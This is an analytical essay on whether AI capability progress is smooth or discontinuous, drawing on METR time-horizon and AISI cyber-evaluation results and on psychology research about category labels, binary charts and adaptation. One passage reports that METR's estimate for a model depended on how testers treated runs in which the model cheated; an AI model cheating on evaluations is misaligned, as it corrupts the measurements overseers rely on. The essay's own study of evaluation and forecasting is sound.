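Approximate continuity limits how much capability each unit of input adds, but not how quickly the inputs grow. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that AI will automate research and development, producing more and better AI systems that would automate still more research. Capability might then rise extremely fast in calendar time while still increasing smoothly with the inputs.

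They present approximate continuity as a background assumption and remark that progress so far does not appear to be so discontinuous. That seems right, but outsiders would have trouble checking it because they'd need to know how much computation and research went into each model, which companies often keep secret.

The pace of progress has already changed. According to METR's figures, time horizons now double nearly twice as fast as they did from 2019 to 2025. gentic.news reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, lowered its estimate of the doubling time for hacking skills from 8 months to 4.7 between November 2025 and February 2026. A change of pace appears on a logarithmic chart as a bend in the curve, not a gap, but forecasts based on a straight line through the earlier points would now be well below actual capabilities.

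It is harder to establish whether any particular model is above the trend. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the measured horizon depended heavily on how the testers treated runs in which the model cheated. R&D World reports that when METR discarded those runs, it estimated a horizon of 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 hours to 11,400. At the current pace, that interval spans almost three years of progress. METR did not consider the number a robust measurement, and a jump equal to a year or more of progress could easily go undetected within that range.

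### A hacking test that one model always failed and two always passed

In December 2026 AISI published a result that looks like a real threshold. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes a test in which a model must break into a simulated company network without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 attempts that ran to the end, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol dates from July and GPT-6 Astra from September, so the success rate rose from zero to 100 percent in about two months.

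These figures count only complete successes, which can hide partial progress, as an earlier AISI test shows. "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended network, and AISI divided the attack into 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, never completed it, but it averaged 16 steps to Mythos Preview's 22. Counting only complete attacks makes this look like a new ability, while the average share of steps completed rose from half to about two thirds.

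The published comparison for Zero Energy lists only successes and failures. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds times and costs for the successful attempts but doesn't report how far GPT-5.6 Sol got. It relays AISI's caution that the older model might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different prompting. The change between the two models was much smaller than the result suggests if GPT-5.6 Sol usually failed near the end, but very large if it never got past the beginning.

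The security company Irregular tested the same two models on a large set of separate challenges, which makes a graded comparison possible. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, success rates rose as follows:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
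| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

These are big improvements for two months, but they are far smaller than a jump from zero to 100 percent. A reader who saw only the elite challenges would conclude that nothing had changed.

Multiplying the chances of many small steps doesn't fully explain why Zero Energy gave such a clean split. In a chain of 32 independent steps, the error rate per step would have to fall more than fiftyfold to raise overall success from 5 percent to 95 percent. A likelier explanation is that all twelve attempts were against the same network. An obstacle that defeats a model on the first attempt will probably defeat it on the tenth, and a model that can overcome the obstacle will usually do so again. The attempts are therefore more like one test repeated twelve times than twelve different tests, and a gradual increase in skill past the difficulty of that one test would turn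 constant failure into constant success.

The result surprised AISI, which had spent five months building the test, Zero Energy. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The surprise shows that AISI had underestimated the pace of progress, but it is weaker evidence of a jump, since fast, steady progress would also have surprised them.

The pass/fail count still has some value, because an attacker who fails at the last step can gain nothing, and a company under attack cares a great deal about whether the attacker finishes. According to Thesis9, AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in OpenAI's safety framework. One criterion for that level is that a model can devise and carry out a complete new attack on a well-defended target. This threshold is set at the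 point where the harm occurs, so all-or-nothing scoring may be appropriate even though the underlying skill varies by degree.

### Whether effects can jump when abilities don't

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who write the newsletter AI Snake Oil, argued in a 2025 essay that AGI is not a milestone because it marks no abrupt change in AI systems' properties or effects on the world. They concluded that a company's announcement that it has built AGI should change nothing for businesses or policymakers.

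"AGI Is Not a Milestone," by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb, which made sense as a goal because nobody could doubt that it had gone off and its effects were immediate. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AGI would not be as unmistakable, because informed people disagree about whether a given system qualifies. When OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen called it AGI, while others saw a marginal improvement.

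It fails on the second count because the economy absorbs new technology slowly. Companies have to develop products, train staff and reorganise their work, and laws have to change. This took decades with electricity and computers. Annual growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3 percent and was remarkable because it lasted.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer fears of a sudden loss of control by separating capability from power. They define capability as a property of the system, its capacity to solve given tasks correctly, and power as its ability to change the surrounding world, which depends on what people allow it to do. Whether an AI can outdo a medical researcher, for example, depends partly on whether society lets it run experiments on patients. For the same reason, they think OpenAI's definition of AGI, which refers to outperforming people at most economically valuable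 work, describes the world and not an AI system. On this view, nobody can identify AGI by its effects until long after its release.

The nuclear bomb, the standard example of a discontinuity, is a less clear contrast than they suggest because it was abrupt by one measure and perhaps not by another. AI Impacts found a jump equal to thousands of years of earlier progress in explosive energy per weight, but no clear progress in explosive energy per dollar.

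Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption is strong for hospitals and banks, but much weaker for someone who doesn't need anyone's cooperation. A criminal with access to a capable model has no workforce to retrain and no regulator to persuade, and the median cost of a successful GPT-6.2 Astra attempt on Zero Energy was only $168. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that people control access, which is a form of power. AISI ran its test with the model's safeguards off and nobody defending the network, and OpenAI offers the more permissive version only to approved security users. That reply is fair as long as the restrictions work and no comparable model is available without them.

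Another objection is that the last step in automating a job could matter far more than the earlier ones. Suppose AI does a fraction *f* of a job *k* times as fast as a person, and a person does the rest at the normal speed. The whole job then goes faster by a factor of

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*).

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If AI works 1,000 times as fast as a person, automating 90 percent of a job makes the whole job about 10 times as fast, and automating 99 percent makes it about 91 times as fast. Automating the last 1 percent makes it 1,000 times as fast. Most of the gain comes from that last step because until then the job still has to wait for the person. The size of the final jump depends on AI's speed. If AI is only 100 times as fast as a person, automating the last 1 percent merely doubles the speed of the job.

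Reliability can have a similar effect. If a company pays $5 to have someone check each document an AI produces, and an undetected mistake costs $1,000, checking is worth the money as long as more than 0.5 percent of documents contain a mistake. A new model that lowers the rate from 0.6 to 0.4 percent would remove the company's reason to employ the checker, even though the model is barely better than the old one. This threshold is real, but it is specific to that company. A hospital where a mistake costs a million dollars would keep its checkers until the rate fell to 0.0005 percent. Because thousands of employers would cross their own thresholds at different times, total employment could change gradually. It would change abruptly if many employers had to follow one rule, such as a regulator's standard for letting AI work unsupervised.

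AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers a related argument that uneven skills could lead to sudden progress. To replace a human driver, a car must be good enough at everything, so by the time it is allowed on the road it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles, and bicycle safety could suddenly improve. AI Impacts replies that large jumps are rare even though one kind of process often replaces another, and that a new technology can usually help people for a while before it replaces them. For example, cars can brake automatically for cyclists before they can drive themselves. The same reply weakens the argument from Amdahl's law for jobs that people can divide up, because if AI does nine tenths of the work, one person can do the remaining tenth for ten projects.

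AI research is the hardest case to dismiss because its output is better AI, which can speed up the next round of research. AI Impacts notes that such a feedback loop would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step is only a little faster than the last. But the difference might not matter much. Suppose capability doubles in 3.6 months and each later doubling takes 10 percent less time than the previous one. The first ten doublings take about 23 months and the next ten about 8. All the remaining doublings, however many, would fit into another four and a half months. Some physical or economic limit would intervene before then, but people living through it would hardly call the progress gradual.

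AI Impacts was not persuaded that this will happen, because feedback loops are common and very few run away. Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI already does a good deal of AI research, and that other things hold progress back, including the cost of computing, slow real-world data collection and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas. But they allow that they could be wrong. They write that self-improving AI might bring "some discontinuities in impact", and they want early-warning systems for it.

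They don't think AGI would provide that warning, since a system could meet a definition of AGI while being far from improving itself, or the reverse. A threshold meant to catch the change would have to refer directly to AI research, as the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework does. According to R&D World, METR concluded in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached that threshold.

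## Why people see a jump at a level boundary

People may see a jump at a cut point even when a system's ability rises steadily through it. The psychologist Henri Tajfel argued in 1959 that when labels divide a graded quantity into classes, people exaggerate the differences between items with different labels and play down the differences between items with the same label. Psychologists call these effects contrast and assimilation. If both apply to AI, a model that moves from the 89th percentile to the 91st, and so from Competent to Expert, could seem to have improved more than one that moves from the 60th to the 85th while staying Competent.

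### Lines, temperatures and job applicants

Tajfel and A. L. Wilkes published the classic test in 1963. They showed people eight lines, one at a time, and asked them to estimate the length of each. According to Brown's *Prejudice* (1995), each line was a little under 1 cm longer than the next shorter one. For some people, the four shorter lines were labelled A and the four longer ones B, though nobody pointed out the pattern. Others saw no letters, or letters assigned at random. People who saw the systematic letters judged most of the lines about as well as everyone else, but they put the gap between the longest A and the shortest B at around 2 cm, twice its real size. Lines with the same letter hardly seemed any more alike, except towards the end of the session.

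The extra centimetre is small next to lines of about 19 cm, and the effect may not have been specific to the boundary. *Memory-Based Judgments About Multiple Categories* (Krueger and Clement, 1994) reports a reanalysis in which the letters made all four short lines seem shorter and all four long lines seem longer. People's average estimates for the two groups were 5.3 cm apart with systematic letters and 4.4 cm apart without them, so the letters widened the perceived difference by about a fifth. The true difference was under 4 cm, so people overestimated it even without systematic letters.

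Other researchers have struggled to repeat the result. Livingston, Andrews and Harnad (1998), in *Categorical Perception Effects Induced by Category Learning*, taught people to sort items into classes and found no such effect when the items varied on only one dimension, as lines do. Corneille, Klein and colleagues (2002), in *On the Role of Familiarity with Units of Measurement in Categorical Accentuation*, did replicate it, and their findings may explain why others had failed. They asked Belgians and Americans to estimate lines in inches or centimetres, and the labels had more influence on people using the unfamiliar unit. People seem to rely on a label when they are unsure of the quantity. Labels may therefore be especially likely to distort how people see AI progress, since most readers know roughly how long a centimetre is but have very little idea what a 12-hour time horizon means.

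The calendar is a better model of a six-level scheme than eight lines in two classes, because its twelve months arbitrarily divide temperatures that change gradually. Krueger and Clement asked 177 Brown University students to estimate the average high and low temperatures in Providence, Rhode Island, on 48 dates. Neighbouring dates were eight days apart, whether they fell in the same month or in different months. Their estimates changed more between months than within them, and 85 percent of the students showed this pattern. The estimates did not jump between months in midsummer or midwinter, when the real temperature was changing direction.

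In a second experiment, students estimated the average high on 30 dates, spaced three days apart, in March, April and May. Their estimates rose by an average of 2.74 °F between consecutive dates in different months, but by only 0.71 °F between consecutive dates in the same month. The real temperature rose by about 1 °F in both cases. Krueger and Clement then tested whether the students had exaggerated the change at the boundary. They fitted a line to each student's estimates for the middle of a month and extended it to the month's first and last days. The students' estimates for those days fell on the line, so they had not added an extra change at the boundary. They had underestimated the warming within each month, which left more of it to appear between months.

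The arithmetic is simple. Suppose each level contains *n* models, each better than the last by the same amount *g*, and people perceive only a share *s* of each improvement inside a level. If they still have the right idea of each level's average, the improvement they see at the cut point is

perceived jump = *g* × (1 + (*n* − 1)(1 − *s*)).

If a level contains ten models and people overlook only a fifth of each improvement within the level, they will see a jump of 2.8*g* at the cut point, nearly three times the real change. On this account, seeing a leap between levels and missing progress within them are the same mistake, and the leap grows with the number of releases in a level.

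The flattening depended on comparing months. When other students each estimated temperatures for only one of the three months, their estimates rose about as steeply as the real temperatures in March and April, and somewhat less steeply in May. A reader who follows several models within a single level may therefore judge them fairly well until the next level comes up.

*Effects of Arbitrarily Placed Category Boundaries on Similarity Judgments* (Rothbart, Davis-Stitt and Hill, 1997) tested whether people treat a division as meaningful because they assume somebody had a reason for putting it there. Participants saw job applicants' scores, sorted into Ideal, Acceptable and Marginal, and rated how similar pairs of applicants were. The researchers moved the cut points so that the same two applicants sometimes shared a label and sometimes did not. Participants rated the pair as more similar when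 they shared a label, even though they had been told that the divisions were arbitrary.

Another of their experiments resembles DeepMind's scheme because it divided a percentile scale into classes. The scale ranked film actors by how politically liberal they were. People judged two actors who were far apart but in the same class to be more alike than two who were closer together but on opposite sides of a boundary.

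### Stronger and weaker labels

The wording of a label may matter too. Foroni and Rothbart (2011), in *Category Boundaries and Category Labels*, showed 233 students nine silhouettes of women, ordered from very thin to very heavy. The students rated how similar pairs of silhouettes were and estimated each one's weight. They then repeated both tasks, some with the scale divided into three parts. The dividing marks alone made no detectable difference. When the parts also had names, such as "anorexic", "normal" and "obese", silhouettes with the same name seemed more alike, and weight estimates for silhouettes with different names moved further apart. Rothbart and other colleagues had earlier found an effect from boundaries without names, so the evidence conflicts on whether names are necessary.

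Some students had to invent the labels themselves. They couldn't have thought the labels reflected something an expert knew and they didn't, but the labels still influenced them.

Foroni and Rothbart call a set of labels strong if the labels differ a lot in how good or bad they sound, moving between classes seems difficult, and the classes seem separate rather than parts of a continuum. Students who rated their labels as stronger showed larger effects, but the correlations were modest, at about 0.3, and came from only 64 students. By these criteria, "Superhuman" is a strong label and "level 5" is a weak one. OpenAI's labels are nouns, and Foroni and Rothbart cite research in which nouns encouraged people to think in separate kinds. People in that research drew stronger inferences about Jane when they heard that she "is a carrot eater" than when they heard that she eats carrots whenever she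 can. Calling a system "an agent" may similarly lead people to stronger inferences than saying that it can work unsupervised for two days.

### How people cut graded evidence in two

Readers of a chart of scores may divide the scores into categories even though the chart has no labels. *The Binary Bias*, by Matthew Fisher and Frank Keil, defines this bias as a tendency to impose categorical distinctions on continuous data. As a result, people notice which side of a line each piece of evidence falls on and give too little weight to how far it is from the line.

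In one of their six studies, which the Association for Psychological Science, in *Binary Bias Distorts How We Integrate Information*, summarises, 605 people each read 17 claims on some topic. A claim might be that one group of scientists had found that a new medication made hunger twice as likely, or four times less likely. Participants then gave their overall impression. Fisher and Keil compared these impressions with what they call an imbalance score:

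imbalance = number of claims in favour − number of claims against,

where a weak claim counts as much as a strong one. The score predicted people's impressions, although the first claim they read also influenced them.

Such counting can be misleading. Suppose that according to nine of the 17 claims, the drug doubles the likelihood of hunger, and according to the other eight, it cuts the likelihood to a quarter. The imbalance is +1, which suggests that the drug makes people slightly hungrier. But if the claims deserve equal weight, the geometric mean of the effects is a reduction of about a quarter.

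Fisher and Keil found the same habit when people looked at bar charts, pie charts and dot plots, compared menu prices, or judged which factories emitted more carbon dioxide. Someone comparing two AI models across 17 benchmarks could easily do the same, counting wins and ignoring margins. A new model that won narrowly on nine benchmarks and lost badly on eight would then look like the better one, which would benefit its developer.

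People also seem to split scales that already have levels into two groups. *Seeing Stars* (2018) reports that shoppers sort five-star ratings into positive and negative ones and do not distinguish enough between 4 and 5 stars, or between 1 and 2. Ocean (2023) also found signs of this binary bias in product ratings, but with the dividing point at 2 stars, and found that people relied most on the average rating. If readers treat DeepMind's six levels the same way, they may reduce them to AGI and not yet AGI, wherever they think that line falls. A move from Competent to Expert would then impress only the people who put the line between those two levels.

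### The lake that did or did not freeze

The experiments so far concern comparisons between items, but AI progress is a change over time. The closest experiment to it is about climate. According to *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the research team's own account, the work began when Grace Liu, then an undergraduate, was looking for local effects of climate change in Princeton, New Jersey, a town without floods or wildfires. Newspaper archives and long-term residents' accounts showed that people used to skate on Lake Carnegie far more often than they do now. The team wondered whether a record of whether the lake froze each winter might impress people more than a record of temperatures.

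*Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu, Snell and colleagues, 2025) tested this in experiments with 799 people, described in detail in SciComm Bites' *Graphs that make the frog jump*. Participants read about Townsville, a fictional town with cold winters and a tradition of skating on its lake. Half then saw a chart of the average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and the others saw a chart showing only whether the lake froze each winter over the same period. The researchers generated both sets of data to be equally correlated with time. Everyone rated how much climate change had affected the town on a scale from 1 to 10.

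The average rating was 7.5 among those who saw the lake chart and 6.6 among those who saw temperatures. With real records from five lakes, the averages were 7.8 and 6.7. People who saw the lake chart also thought the temperature had risen more, although only the other group had seen the temperatures.

Across the experiments the difference was 0.40 standard deviations (*d* = 0.40), with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.26 to 0.54. If ratings follow a bell curve, the chance that a randomly chosen viewer of the lake chart gives a higher rating than a randomly chosen viewer of the temperature chart is

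Φ(*d*/√2) = Φ(0.28) ≈ 61 percent,

where an ineffective format would give 50 percent. This is a real effect, but most of the variation in people's ratings has nothing to do with the chart.

Liu and colleagues think the yes/no chart creates an illusion of a sudden shift. Suppose the probability of a freeze falls steadily from 90 percent to 10 percent over 80 winters. In the first ten winters the lake will fail to freeze once or twice, and in the last ten it will freeze once or twice. In between, chance will produce runs, such as five frozen winters followed by four open ones. A viewer who looks for the moment when the lake stopped freezing will find a plausible one at the end of some run, although the probability of a freeze never changed abruptly.

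To test the idea, the team asked 398 people in follow-up experiments whether they noticed a change point, meaning a clear shift in the pattern, and in which year the shift was greatest. Among those who saw the lake chart, 73 percent reported a change point, compared with 56 percent of those who saw temperatures. The lake chart group also agreed more closely on the year. In both groups, people who reported a change point rated the impact higher.

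That last result fits the team's explanation but doesn't establish it, because people who already think the change is large may be more likely to see a break in it. The two charts differ in subject as well as format. A lost skating season is easier to care about than a rise of a few degrees, and the researchers mention emotional connection and reduced mental effort as other possible causes. A chart that marked each winter as above or below a temperature with no practical meaning would isolate the effect of the format.

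Of the people who saw a gradual trend as a continuous chart, 56 percent also found a sudden shift in it. The yes/no format made an already common error more common, raising the share by 17 percentage points to 73 percent.

### An illusion or a correction

These results can be read as a warning about levels, since people who saw a yes/no record of a gradual trend were more likely to report a jump that had not occurred. But people adapt to slow change and may stop noticing it, so the results can also be read as an argument for levels. On that reading, the temperature chart left its viewers too complacent and the lake chart partly corrected them. Rachit Dubey, one of the researchers, told Grist, "We are not hoodwinking people", since both charts represent the same amount of warming.

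Both readings can be right because they concern different judgments. Townsville had no sudden shift, so people who named a year for one were wrong, and the lake chart made this mistake more common. But nobody knows the correct rating, from 1 to 10, for the effect of climate change on a fictional town. If it is 8, the lake chart brought people closer to the truth, and if it is 6, the chart misled them. The experiment therefore shows that the chart distorted how people saw the shape of the trend, but not whether they misjudged its size.

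Which judgment about AI progress matters depends on the decision. A school deciding whether to revise its courses may benefit from anything that makes it notice a large change. An investor who wants to know which company made the breakthrough needs to know the shape of the trend, and it would be a mistake to credit a company just because its model crossed a cut point.

### Eighty winters and a single crossing

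A record of frozen winters differs from an AGI level in one important way: the lake crosses its cut point many times. Cold winters still occur in a warming climate, so the record switches back and forth, with the frozen winters gradually becoming rarer. Let *b* be the warming per year and σ the standard deviation of winter temperatures around the trend. If the variation follows a bell curve, the chance of a freeze takes

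2.56 × σ / *b*

years to fall from 90 to 10 percent. With warming of 0.03 °C a year and a standard deviation of 1 °C (invented but reasonable numbers), that is about 85 years. A viewer can count the frozen winters in the first and last decades and recover the trend, so the yes/no data still contain information about its pace.

Unlike winter temperatures, the capability of the best available AI system does not go up and down from year to year. Once some system has reached a level, the record for the field stays at that level unless someone changes the criterion, so σ in the formula is close to zero. A yearly record of whether AGI exists would be "no" every year until the cut point was passed and "yes" every year after, whether capability passed it gradually or suddenly. Viewers who reported a change point would be reading the record correctly, and would be wrong only if they assumed that capability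 had changed as abruptly as the label.

This makes it risky to carry the result over from lakes to AGI. The false jump might be stronger, since the record contains one obvious break and nobody has to imagine it. The benefit would probably be weaker, since viewers would see no change in all the years before the break, whereas the lake chart shows open winters becoming more frequent long before the last freeze. (Repeated declarations that AGI has arrived do blur the record a little.)

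A long list of separate yes/no results would be much more like the lake. Suppose a chart recorded, for each of 200 professional tasks, the month in which an AI system first did it as well as a skilled person. Each task would change from no to yes in a single month, but these changes would be spread over years, and a reader could see them accumulate. The lake results are better evidence about how people would see this chart than about how they would see a single line marked AGI.

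### What carries over to AI

Some false jumps don't require any psychological bias. In most of these experiments, people could see the line, score or silhouette along with its label, but news readers may get only the label. If they hear only that a system has gone from Competent to Expert, their best guess is that it went from the middle of one level to the middle of the other. If systems are spread evenly within each level, those middles are the 70th and 94.5th percentiles, so a careful reader would estimate an improvement of 24.5 points. For a system that went from the 89th percentile to the 91st, that estimate is about twelve times too large. Contrast and assimilation could add to this error, but printing the score beside the level would remove most of it.

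The finding that seems safest to apply to AI is that people judge items with the same label to be more alike. Studies found this with job applicants, silhouettes and remembered temperatures, and the effect persisted after an explicit warning that the cut points were arbitrary. There is weaker evidence that people also exaggerate differences at the boundary itself. Foroni and Rothbart found this clearly in weight estimates but only marginally in similarity ratings, and Krueger and Clement could explain their staircase without it.

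It is less clear that these findings apply to OpenAI's levels. In every experiment, the researchers could measure a quantity on both sides of the boundary, so they could say how large the real difference was. OpenAI's levels lack such a quantity, so nobody can say how much a reader exaggerates the difference between a reasoner and an agent. The labels may also be informative in a way that the letters A and B were not. If a product can now act for days without supervision, customers can do something new with it, and the impression of a large change might be accurate.

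### An experiment on AI levels

Researchers could settle the matter for AI by combining the design that Rothbart and colleagues used for job applicants with the change-point question from the lake experiments. They would invent a history of, say, twelve model releases whose time horizons grow at a constant rate. One group would see the horizons on a chart, a second would see only each model's level, and a third would see both. The researchers would vary the cut points between participants, so that the same two models shared a level for some people but not for others. They would then ask which of two equal improvements was larger, and when progress had been fastest. Both questions have correct answers, unlike a rating of impact.

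Half of the participants in each group should see a history with a real jump in it, such as four doublings at once. Otherwise the study could not distinguish people who are better at detecting jumps from people who report them more readily. Psychologists separate the two with a measure of sensitivity,

*d*′ = *z*(hits) − *z*(false alarms),

where hits are the share of people who report a jump when there was one, false alarms are the share who report a jump when there wasn't, and *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose the false alarms matched the lake study, at 56 percent for the chart and 73 percent for levels, and the hits were 80 and 90 percent. Sensitivity would then be 0.69 for the chart and 0.67 for levels. Levels would have raised the number of real jumps that people noticed without making them any better at telling a real jump from a false one.

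Such a study would not be expensive. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two averages as large as the one Liu and colleagues found, at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.40² ≈ 98

people in each group. An effect half that size would take about 390. Comparing sensitivity would need more people, since each participant gives only a yes or a no.

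The researchers should show some participants numbered levels and others the names Competent, Expert and Superhuman, to measure how much of any effect comes from the wording. They could also present the releases a few days apart instead of on one page, because people usually learn about AI one announcement at a time. By the next announcement, they may remember the last model's level but not its score.

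## How progress inside a level goes unnoticed

In 2023, DeepMind's table of levels listed ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 and Gemini as examples of Emerging AGI and marked Competent AGI as "not yet achieved". By the September 2025 revision, Morris and colleagues had renamed level 4 in the table but left those entries unchanged. The surrounding text still described the field as of September 2023. A reader who checked the table in both years would have found no sign of progress.

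Time horizons grew much longer over the same period. On METR's chart, GPT-4, the leading model when the table first appeared, has a horizon of a few minutes. The best models reached about an hour in March 2025, and Kinniment and colleagues report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026. If GPT-4's horizon was five minutes, 27 hours is 324 times as long, or a little over eight doublings.

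These figures come from different sets of tasks. The November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and METR had warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the old set. Even if the 27-hour figure were five times too high, the horizon would still have grown 65-fold. A better reason for caution is Nguyen and Fithian's finding that tasks hardly get harder for AI as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. The first two and a half doublings, from 5 minutes to 30, were therefore probably easy, which leaves almost six harder ones.

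The Emerging level is wide because it starts at an unskilled person and ends at the median skilled adult. In French translation, it runs from knowing no French to being an average professional translator. A student could study for years, pass every exam and still be Emerging. The "most tasks" rule widens the level further, since a model could become superhuman at a third of all tasks and still be rated Emerging.

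### Whether today's models have left the first level

DeepMind does not appear to have published new ratings since, so the official level of late-2026 models is unclear. The nearest thing to a re-rating comes from Shane Legg, who co-wrote the levels paper. In September 2026 he rejected statements by OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive that AGI had arrived, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). He doubted that GPT-6 Astra met even OpenAI's own definition of AGI, and gave a 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028.

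The remark about OpenAI's definition doesn't help much, because that definition corresponds to Exceptional AGI, and a system could fall short of it and still be Competent or Expert. The forecast is more useful, because if "minimal AGI" means roughly what Legg's older definition meant, it corresponds to Competent, which Legg thought in September no system had reached. According to Constantin's *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (2026), DeepMind's public message that month was that AGI is close.

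Test results are mixed. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimization tasks, which would make them at least Competent there. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America reports. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees, though that standard may well be higher than what the median skilled adult achieves. A model's overall rating would depend on how many tasks of each kind a benchmark contained, and DeepMind has never settled on a list of tasks.

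So either the Emerging level has covered about eight doublings of the time horizon, or the best models have left it and nobody has said so officially. The scheme is also out of date in its assumptions about autonomy. Morris and colleagues expected that AI would usually need to reach Expert AGI before it could lead the work, with a person only guiding it or doing parts of it. In METR's tests, models now work alone on tasks that would take a skilled person three working days. If those models are still Emerging, a policymaker can learn very little from the label about what they can do.

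### Getting used to it

A wide level leaves people with nothing to mark the change inside it. They may also stop noticing change because they get used to it, and the best measurements of this come from research on weather. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) studied how long unusual temperatures keep seeming unusual. They collected 2.18 billion tweets posted from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and used a list of words to pick out those about weather. For each county and week, they compared the number of weather tweets with the current temperature and with temperatures at that time of year over the previous 15 years. They measured how unusual the weather was against the averages for 1981 to 1990, and allowed for rain, humidity, cloud and the number of Twitter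 users.

People tweeted more about the weather when a cold week was 3 °C colder than the old average. But the extra tweets disappeared in counties that had had such weeks for more than five years in a row. Unusual heat seemed to become ordinary even faster, although that estimate was less precise and came only from humid places. People seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier, especially two to four years earlier.

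People stopped remarking on extreme temperatures but didn't get used to the discomfort. Moore and colleagues also measured the mood of tweets that didn't mention the weather, and found that extreme temperatures still lowered it after five to ten years of exposure.

The mathematics of a moving baseline explains why a steady trend can escape comment indefinitely. If *T* is the temperature in year *y*, the baseline is a weighted average of earlier years,

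*B*(*y*) = *w*₂*T*(*y* − 2) + *w*₃*T*(*y* − 3) + … + *w*₈*T*(*y* − 8),

where the weights add up to 1. If the temperature rises by *b* degrees every year, the gap between this year and the baseline is

*T*(*y*) − *B*(*y*) = *b* × (average lag in years).

If the climate warms by 0.05 °C a year and people's sense of normal lags by an average of four years, each year seems 0.2 °C warmer than normal. That gap will be the same in 60 years, when total warming has reached 3 °C. When Moore and colleagues applied their estimated baseline to 40 climate simulations of a high-emissions century, 26 percent of years seemed cooler than normal.

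Something similar may happen with AI. If people compare a new model with the one they were using *L* months ago, and horizons double every *D* months, the new model's horizon is 2^(*L*/*D*) times as long. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, a person who remembers last year's model sees a tenfold improvement, while one who upgrades every two months sees an improvement of about 50%. Neither ratio grows over time, so the comparison never shows the accumulated change. People could still notice an acceleration, because a smaller *D* makes both ratios larger.

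The five years in the weather study shouldn't be carried over to AI, where people might adapt in months. A count of tweets also measures what people think is worth mentioning, not what they know. Someone who no longer tweets about mild winters may still remember that winters used to be colder. Moore and colleagues also studied only ordinary temperatures. They suspect that storms and wildfires would be harder to get used to, and the same might be true of a spectacular AI result.

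People adapt to changes in the weather, which has no levels, so adaptation clearly doesn't need them. A level with a fixed criterion could even counteract adaptation. If the standard for Competent AGI stays the same as in 2023, people can check AI against it even after they have grown used to chatbots. Liu and colleagues' frozen-lake charts worked partly this way, because whether a lake freezes doesn't depend on what people have come to expect. But a fixed criterion helps only at the boundary between levels, because the scheme gives people nothing fixed to compare AI with inside a level.

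### GPT-5 and the numbers in product names

Most ChatGPT users have probably never heard of Emerging AGI, but they know the names GPT-4 and GPT-5. Numbered product names are informal levels, because they divide a long series of gradually improving models into a few ordered classes. These classes have no set thresholds. A company decides which model gets the next whole number, and can base that choice on marketing as much as on capability.

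When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, 29 months after GPT-4, many users and commentators were disappointed, and some took it as a sign that progress was stalling. METR had tested the model, and a forum writer posted the results in tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. How impressive that is depends on the comparison:

| Compared with | Its horizon | GPT-5's horizon is longer by a factor of |
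|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | about 5 minutes | 27 |
| o3, April 2025 | 92 minutes | 1.5 |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 110 minutes | 1.25 |

(METR's paper on time horizons gives o3 about 110 minutes, which would make the step from o3 smaller still.)

GPT-5 was close to the trend on METR's tasks, so people who inferred a stall from it were wrong about the pace there. METR added o3 to its chart in April and GPT-5 112 days later. If horizons double every 210 days, roughly the historical rate, they should grow by a factor of 1.45 in that time. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025 and 185 days for 2024, and concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than before, without any very large jumps.

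The name may have contributed to the mistake by leading people to expect a whole level's worth of improvement on release day. Most of that improvement had already arrived under names such as GPT-4o and o3. If this explanation is right, people who went straight from GPT-4 to GPT-5 should have been more impressed than people who switched from o3.

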